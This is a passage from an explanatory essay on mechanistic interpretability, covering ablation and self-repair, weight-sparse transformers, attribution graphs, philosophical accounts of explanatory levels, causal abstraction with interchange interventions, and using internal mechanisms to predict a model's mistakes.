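1. Write down what each component in the circuit is supposed to respond to. For example, one head might respond only to which name appears twice.
2. Run the model on a prompt, but give that head its activation from another, randomly chosen prompt in which the same name appears twice. Do the same for every other component in the circuit, matching whatever it is supposed to respond to.
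3. Give everything outside the circuit activations from random prompts.
4. Compare the model's performance with its normal performance.

If the explanation is right, these swaps should not affect performance. But performance will fall if the head also carries information about the shop or the drink and later layers use it.

Leo Gao, who wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and was the first author of the GPT-4 work, says that the strictest measures researchers can think of give every existing method "a score of precisely zero", so they have to use weaker ones. An explanation that scores zero can still be partly true, because strict tests disturb so much of the model at once that small omissions can add up to total failure. The 14 pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found for closing a bracket failed the team's strictest test in this way.

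### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Wang and colleagues found that when they removed the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that had been doing little began to copy the name, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Some heads also lower the score of the right answer, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for "Mary", and a second head responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. Removing the first head also stops the second from subtracting anything. If a backup head then adds 1.5, the total falls only from 2 to 1.5. The ablation makes the first head's contribution look like 0.5, when it was 3.

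Backup heads may do almost nothing until another part of the model fails, so a study of the intact model could easily miss them. Nikankin and colleagues found a different kind of redundancy in arithmetic, where several rules were already contributing to the right answer before the ablation.

Researchers can partly avoid self-repair, where other components compensate for a removed one, by holding those components at their original activations. This measures what the removed component contributed directly, but not what the model would do without it. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know both. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that self-repair and attention heads that push against the answer make even informal arguments about a model hard in practice, because whoever makes the argument has to show that no hidden structure would change the conclusion.

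### Training models to have small circuits

Another option is to train models that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

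They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the model's whole training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The model also did much worse when they removed only the circuit, so the circuits passed the tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

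The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has just 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron in an early MLP layer is active on any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

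A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. They also predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average and make the model add an unnecessary bracket. Both predictions held in the full model. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

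Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit has well over 1,500 attention channels, while Gao and colleagues' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs to be simple. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they explained in detail because those looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Even for the quotation circuit, the explanation uses 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's components and the rest of the network, and some of those components do other things in other kinds of text.

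Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They would be fully confident in their circuits only after testing them with some version of causal scrubbing.

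Sparse models could still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, which is not true of ordinary models.

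Ordinary models may have smaller circuits than researchers thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used a better way of estimating how much each neuron contributes to an answer, and found that a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons was almost perfectly faithful to the original model. With an older method, neurons had seemed to need larger circuits than SAE features did, so some of the apparent complexity came from that method.

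### Several circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits within a network that computes XOR, each of which gave the right answer every time on its own. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit by treating its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched their activations. On average, about 536 descriptions fit each circuit. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect, but many of the descriptions were substantively different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

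A stricter test did not determine which algorithm a network used to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues took two different XOR algorithms and looked for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if changing those neurons affected the network's output exactly as changing the steps would affect the algorithm's answer. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

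It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which are much larger than the networks Méloux and colleagues studied but also do far more things. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

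Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. This works as long as the competing explanations agree about the case in question. But two circuits that give the same answers on every prompt researchers tried may disagree about a new one, and if someone disables one circuit, the other may keep the behaviour going. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several may be equally small, and the model might use a slightly larger one.

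### Attribution graphs

Anthropic has applied a less strict method to a commercial model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a replacement model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. These features replace all the MLP neurons, while the attention layers are unchanged.

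For a small 18-layer model, the best version had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. That figure excludes prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, where it was at least 80 percent confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a version with 30 million features had an average reconstruction error of about 22 percent, compared with about 12 percent for the small model.

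To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors by hand:

1. They record what the original model did on the prompt, and fix the attention patterns at those values.
2. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. The contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second.
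4. They draw the features, tokens, error terms and possible outputs as the nodes of an attribution graph, with the contributions as arrows, and remove those that hardly affect the answer.
5. They group features with similar meanings by hand, then change some of these groups in the original model to test the result.

The evidence that the explanation is right comes from the experiments in step 5, not from the exact match in step 2, which the error terms guarantee. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This confirms that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas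 to Austin.

Removing nodes makes a graph easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error terms or removed nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Models now routinely write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

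### Where the graphs fail

Some graphs leave out the most interesting step because they treat attention patterns as fixed. When Haiku completed "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that the answer came from an earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

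In other graphs, the error terms hide the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software. They could not find what had set off the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The transcoder's training data had included little text like this. Attackers often use such text, so the method may work worst where an explanation would be most useful for safety.

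The graphs also normally show only active features, but a model's output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it made up an answer about someone would require knowing what suppressed those features.

Even a readable graph may describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the features' influence in the graph. When they changed activations in both the original model and the replacement model that the graph describes, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

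Part of the reason is that a cross-layer feature can skip steps. For one prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. This shortens the graph but can hide steps the model really takes. In a small logic network whose workings were already known, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* found that such transcoders could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this.

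### Improvements since 2025

In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to show which pairs of features cause a head to attend to a particular token. This fills a large gap, but the results are often complicated because many heads act together. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) simplifies them by training an existing model further to remove most of its attention connections. In GPT-2, the graphs then needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 percent of the effect. But these graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work quite as the original does.

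Better transcoders have brought smaller gains. A graph's replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that does not pass through an error term. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a cross-layer transcoder that can divide its active features freely among the layers had the best replacement score of four designs. But it beat a version with a fixed number of active features in each layer by only 0.04 on replacement score and 0.008 on completeness.

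Researchers may not always need a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than plain neurons, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that one set of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical levels of sparsity, while another did not. It also found that many transcoder features were effectively individual neurons.

Automation could make it practical to study many more prompts. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a circuit, groups the neurons that play similar roles, and has a language model describe each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a method that also reduces the work of grouping and labelling features. These tools make it faster to describe a graph, but they can't recover anything the graph left out.

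## Choosing the level at which to describe a model

An attribution graph leaves out nearly everything that happens inside a model. Most of that detail is unnecessary, but the graph for the question about the Second World War also left out the interesting part, which was how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. Researchers need a standard for what an explanation must contain so that they can tell harmless omissions from harmful ones. Philosophers of science have argued about such standards for years, mostly with examples from biology.

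### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, gives a role to channels in the cell's membrane but doesn't specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore called it a "mechanism sketch", an explanation with gaps still to fill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* recounts, other philosophers objected that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least make it no worse.

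Craver and David Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details count towards completeness. A complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than another contains all the factors relevant to that contrast, and no others. Suppose the question is why Haiku named Austin rather than Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Texas" features are relevant, because the answer changed when researchers swapped them for "California" features. Whatever makes Haiku answer with the name of a city is not relevant, since both answers are cities, but it would be relevant to why Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "I don't know".

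Much then depends on what "relevant" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it can't cover everything that makes any difference at all, because changes in the forces between individual atoms often slightly affect what a cell does, and biologists don't consider their explanations incomplete for ignoring them.

*Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (Levy and Bechtel) defends explanations that leave out what the parts are like and keep only the pattern of connections between them. *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* (Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, 2023) gives the example of an epidemic. People mostly meet others in their own circle, which should keep a disease local, but a few long-range contacts are enough to make the chain between any two people short, so the disease can spread quickly. Details about who those people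 are would add nothing to this explanation of why it spread quickly rather than slowly.

Sometimes the finer level doesn't contain the answer in a usable form. Krickel and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, in which misfolded proteins spread through the brain in a typical pattern. Some patients have lost cognitive abilities at a stage when others have not, and the proteins don't explain this difference. A 2017 study divided the brain into 90 regions and found that patients did worse on cognitive tests when the normally best-connected regions had become less connected. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to look for the cause in how regions are connected.

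Low-level detail seems to make an explanation worse when it replaces the general cause, although the philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that extra detail never does so and at most explains too much. Smoking causes lung cancer through several carcinogens, so an explanation that named only one would miss many cases. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. Someone who knew only that scarlet targets cause pecking would not expect the pigeon to peck at a crimson one.

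An explanation can also be too coarse. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it. A single variable that is "on" whenever the target is red or someone is tickling the pigeon would predict the pecking perfectly. But it wouldn't show that a blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to the red target and not from responding to tickling. The same problem could arise with a network if researchers gave one label to two mechanisms that usually produce the same output, and then disabled only one of them.

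### When finer detail stops mattering

Woodward proposes a condition for when it is safe to ignore the details. Let $X$ stand for the coarse variables, $Y$ for the fine ones and $E$ for the outcome. If $E(x, y)$ is the outcome when someone sets $X$ to $x$ and $Y$ to $y$, then $Y$ is irrelevant to $E$ conditional on $X$ when

$$E(x, y) = E(x, y') \quad \text{for every } x, \text{ and for all } y \text{ and } y' \text{ compatible with } x$$

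Once the coarse variables $X$ are set, further changes in the details $Y$ don't affect the outcome $E$. Woodward also requires that changing $X$ sometimes changes $E$, and that changing $Y$ sometimes changes $E$ when $X$ is free to vary. The last requirement limits the definition to details that do affect $E$, though only through $X$.

The pressure of a gas is the standard example. A litre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and it takes six numbers to give the position and velocity of each. But the pressure is very nearly

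$$P = \frac{N k T}{V}$$

where $N$ is the number of molecules, $T$ the temperature, $V$ the volume and $k$ a constant. Speeding up the molecules raises the pressure, so the details matter. They matter because faster molecules mean a higher temperature, however, and rearranging the molecules without changing $N$, $T$ or $V$ leaves the pressure practically the same. Three numbers do the work of more than $10^{23}$.

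Woodward says that the condition is almost true of gases. If every molecule were moving parallel to one wall, there would be no pressure on that wall, whatever the temperature. Such arrangements are so improbable that nobody needs to worry about them. This defence is weaker for a language model, because people who write jailbreaks search for the rare inputs on which a good general description fails.

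The condition also applies to one outcome at a time. The temperature and volume of a gas are enough to predict its pressure, but not which way a speck of dust in it will drift next, because that depends on the particular molecules that hit the speck.

The same question applies to the Dallas example, where the coarse variable is the state that Haiku represents internally and the details include the city named in the prompt. In the "California" swap, the state determined the answer even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". But because of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the city probably still affects how likely "Austin" is. A description that mentions only the state may therefore identify the most likely answer without giving the exact probabilities correctly.

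Woodward's condition requires every pattern of activations that counts as "Texas" to have the same effect. It isn't enough for two different patterns to both lead to "Austin". *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for partial cases, in which the coarse description screens off some low-level details but others remain relevant. Llama3-8B's arithmetic looks like a partial case, since its narrow rules explain the effect of switching some of them off but not which sums the intact model gets wrong.

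Two critics of Woodward, Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, argue that an account like his should always favour the finest level, because a complete physical theory would answer every question that a coarse explanation answers, and others too. By the same argument, a network's weights would already be its complete explanation. Woodward replies that an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and that it isn't enough to know such an account could be derived in principle. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, but in the mid-1950s he said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred. Other physicists later won a Nobel Prize for working that out. Woodward claims only that, when the condition holds, a coarse explanation of the outcome is no worse than the full derivation would be, and that this is a fact about the system rather than about what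 people find convenient.

### A chip that its engineers understand

Even perfect data can mislead if a system is described at the wrong level. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, and studied it as neuroscientists would study a brain. They could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors. As the chip's "behaviours", they used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

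Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. A transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and any program that relies on that operation fails without it. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, so a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. They also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in producing it. Other methods picked up real signals, such as the clock that synchronises the chip's parts, but Jonas and Kording could recognise those signals because they already knew the chip's design.

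Engineers understand the chip through several levels between transistors and games. Transistors form logic gates, and gates form units that store or add numbers. Those units carry out instructions, and a game is a long list of instructions. Someone who knows that an instruction adds two numbers can work out its effect on the game without knowing which transistors did the adding. The experiments linked transistors directly to games without using these intermediate levels.

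*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's well-known version of this idea to neural networks. Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. For a network that adds, the goal is to produce the sum. The algorithm might be the school method of carrying digits or a collection of narrow rules, and the implementation is a series of matrix multiplications on a computer chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation but still want to find the algorithm.

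The chip study shows that ablation, in particular, can mislead. If removing a component breaks only one of a few tasks, the component may still be a general-purpose part that the other tasks didn't need. But the comparison with networks is limited, because engineers designed the chip's transistors to be interchangeable, while training can produce specialised neurons such as curve detectors. Researchers can also do much more with networks than remove parts and observe what fails.

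The study also does not show that people should avoid low levels altogether. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models from the top down and criticise mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many nested levels. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step or explain it in terms of ion channels. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and neither is more real than the other.

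### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Researchers can test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by changing both and comparing the results. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach, building on a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making matching changes to the network's activations.

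Suppose a network takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and correctly outputs their sum. Someone proposes that it first computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$, and that certain activations in the middle of the network hold $a + b$. An interchange intervention tests this by moving the activations from one run to another:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations that are supposed to hold $a + b$. They should represent 9.
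2. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which it normally answers 6.
3. During this second run, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. With 9 in place of $1 + 2$, it adds 3 and gives 12.

If the network also answers 12, the proposal has passed one test. It is a weak test, because the source numbers are each exactly 3 larger than the base numbers. Swapping in any two of them would add 6 to the answer, so the activations could just as well hold $a + c$ or $b + c$. A source of (3, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

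| What the swapped activations hold | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (3, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 16 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

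$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with the same answer after the swap}}{\text{number of pairs tested}}$$

This is close to a direct test of Woodward's condition. The number 9 can come from 4 + 5, 3 + 6 or many other pairs. If the network's answer after the swap depends only on the 9, how the 9 arose makes no further difference. As with any test on examples, a high score applies only to the kinds of input tested.

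### Finding the activations to swap

The hard part is knowing which activations to swap. The simplest choice is a set of neurons, but if a variable is spread over many neurons that also do other things, swapping whole neurons will disturb too much. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations:

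$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with some coordinates taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

Distributed alignment search learns $\phi$ by adjusting it until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. It normally restricts $\phi$ to something like a rotation, which can mix neurons but can't bend or fold the space they form. This restriction assumes that the network represents the variable along straight directions.

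Even a rotation gives researchers a lot of freedom. For example, a network might store $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate neurons and add all three at once in the next layer, without ever computing $a + b$ as a separate step. But a rotation can replace the first two neurons with coordinates for their sum and difference, apart from a scaling factor. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. Replacing only the sum with the one from (3, 6, 9) gives a sum of 9 and leaves the difference at −1, so the two neurons now hold 4 and 5. The network then outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, the same answer as an algorithm that computes $a + b$ first and then adds $c$.

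The same swap works for every pair of inputs, so the algorithm gets a perfect score, and so would one that begins with $a + c$. Both algorithms correctly describe how the network responds to these swaps. But the network has no part that adds $a$ and $b$, so someone who wanted to find and remove that part would fail. Méloux and colleagues found a similar result in their XOR networks, where two different algorithms passed this kind of test.

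### When any algorithm fits

With a more powerful alignment map, the test can stop meaning anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, under some fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can;
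- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, this works because the activations still identify the input exactly. A complicated enough map can use them to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and then supply activations that make the later layers produce that output. The map itself then carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples.

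Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. For one task, they trained a small three-layer network to say whether two comparisons agree. The answer is "true" if both pairs of items match or neither does. With a linear map, the score for the natural algorithm, which makes the two comparisons first, fell sharply in the third layer. This seemed to show where the network keeps the results of the comparisons. But with a more powerful map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer distinguished between them. With the most powerful map, the score was above 80 percent even for a network with random weights.

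Their second task used Pythia language models and sentences like the ones about Mary and John. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person the sentence introduced. The map aligned this algorithm perfectly with models whose weights were still random, and less accurately with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task. These results go further than the theorem in one respect, because its proof assumes that the network does the task.

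The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers still have to find it. For a third algorithm, which copies the first item before doing anything else, every map tested scored around 50 percent on the comparison task. Further experiments suggested that the maps were still too simple, because the network did seem to contain the information.

### Ways to restrict the map

These results cast doubt on a high score only when the map was flexible enough to do the task itself. Most research on causal abstraction uses linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose roughly alongside the model's ability to do the task, which the model began to acquire after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 percent from the start of training. The linear map therefore seems to have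 measured something about the model, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

Some networks appear to represent certain variables in ways other than as straight directions, and a linear map could miss these variables. The right algorithm would then get a low score because of the map's limitations, and a researcher might wrongly reject it.

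Another option is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the score was low. The map had apparently captured facts about particular names rather than how the model handles names in general. This is a good test, but its strength depends on how much the new cases differ from the training cases. The powerful maps did work on new examples of the kind they had trained on, including in random networks.

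Researchers could also count the complexity of an explanation's map against it, much as ARC's surprise accounting counts every assumption. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the model never uses. Some proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, and others proposed counting the bits needed to describe it. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with only one or two layers reached perfect scores as training went on. Knowing that a simpler map became sufficient is more informative than knowing the perfect score alone. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide case by case.

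The easiest safeguard is probably to run the same procedure on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. If the algorithm fits the random network equally well, the score is not evidence that the trained network learned that algorithm.

### Matching the level to the question

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that what counts as relevant in a network depends on what someone wants to know. They discuss CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, a weakness that ordinary testing had not revealed.

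Describing CLIP as a model that recognises objects is too coarse here, because it leads to the wrong prediction for the labelled apple. A map of the pixels that influenced the decision would highlight the label but would not explain why it outweighed the fruit. The useful description was between these two levels. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so the word "phone" can have much the same effect as a picture of a phone. This finding gives us reason to expect similar errors with other objects and labels. Predicting how large the label must be to change CLIP's answer would also require knowing the strengths of the connections.

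Williams and colleagues conclude from the variety of such questions that there is no single true way to divide up a network, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree. They hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to extract, and that a faithful explanation has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The two views can be reconciled. Researchers choose which outcome they care about and how finely to describe it, but whether the variables at that level control the outcome, and whether the ignored details make a further difference, depends on the network. Interchange interventions can show that researchers were wrong about either.

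A level of description suits a question if it meets three conditions. Changing its variables must change the outcome being asked about, and finer details must make no further difference that matters to the person asking. The mapping between the variables and the network's activations must also be simple enough that the mapping itself doesn't account for the explanation's success. If two levels meet these conditions, the coarser one is easier to use and leaves out nothing that matters for that question.

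All of this holds only over some range of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hooke's law, which says that the force from a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched. Engineers can apply the law without knowing about the atoms in the metal, but it fails once the stretch is large enough to damage the spring. They can measure where that happens. Researchers could similarly find where a coarse description of a network starts to fail by running interchange interventions on increasingly unusual inputs and recording where the score begins to drop.

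## Predicting what a model will do

Finding where a description of a model's internals stops being accurate could warn people that the model is about to make mistakes. But the description is only useful for this if people couldn't get the same warning by watching the model's outputs. It is hard to predict a model's next answer more accurately than its outputs already allow, and knowledge of the internals helps mostly when nobody can easily check whether that answer is right. A good record is weaker evidence on unfamiliar inputs, because the model may have got earlier questions right for reasons that no longer apply. Running a model today also shows very little about how it will behave after further training.

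### An explanation that depended on the format

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), an early study of a large model, ran into the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It examines how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has to work out which answer is right and then find that answer's label, such as "C". The researchers found a small set of attention heads and MLPs that seemed to do the second step. They could greatly simplify the calculations inside the heads that pick the letter without making those heads do worse on ordinary questions. The simplified calculation seemed to rely partly on a feature for "the Nth item in a list".

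When the researchers included questions with random labels, their explanation covered only part of what the heads did. If it had been complete, the heads should have worked in the same way whatever the labels were. The results on ordinary questions had not shown this gap.

### Checking whether the model is using its usual method

A partial explanation can still be useful for noticing when a model has stopped following it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this approach to try to predict, without knowing the correct answers, whether each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers was right. They reasoned that a model which reliably answers a type of question must have a systematic method for doing so, and that an answer to a new question produced without that method is more likely to be wrong.

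They call their main method counterfactual simulation. It uses the interchange interventions described earlier, and it starts from an algorithm that researchers have already matched to the model's activations. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, the key variable is whether the right answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the new prompt is "When Ana and Luis went to the park, Luis gave a ball to". The right answer is Ana, the first name. The check works as follows:

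1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations that should hold "first".
2. Take an old prompt that the model got right, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is the second name.
3. Run the model on the old prompt, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones. If they really hold "first", the model should now answer "Mary".
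4. Repeat this with several old prompts. The share of swaps that give the expected answer is the score.

A low score suggests that the model didn't work out the position properly on the new prompt, so its answer there is suspect.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. One used the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

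They used five tasks. Besides the names task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a range (PriceTag), recall facts (RAVEL), answer exam questions on many subjects (MMLU), and follow an instruction to answer as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter (UnlearnHP). They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, and picked ones that made the model noticeably less accurate. The table gives one change for each task, with the best of four settings for confidence.

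| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

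Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested, and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84 percent across the changes. The probe's result on PriceTag shows the danger of testing only on familiar inputs. It scored 0.955 on the original prompts, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed.

The method worked best where researchers already understood the mechanism well. On MMLU, whose questions range from law to abstract algebra, they could use only the mechanism for picking an option from a list, and on familiar questions the model's confidence predicted slightly better than the method did. Knowing what a right answer looks like also helped. For the currency change, the version that scored 0.86 extracted the model's verdict from its free-form answer. A version that used only the probabilities of the first few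 tokens scored 0.62, no better than confidence.

Huang and colleagues also found that a better match between the algorithm and the model generally gave better predictions, until the match was nearly perfect. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its answer is wrong. So an explanation can be faithful to the model and still miss the step that causes a mistake.

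Each check requires running the model many times on an existing prompt, so the method can't forecast how often the model will fail on prompts nobody has written. But it doesn't need examples of wrong answers, except to measure how well it works, and that could be important for rare failures.

### When a simple probe is enough

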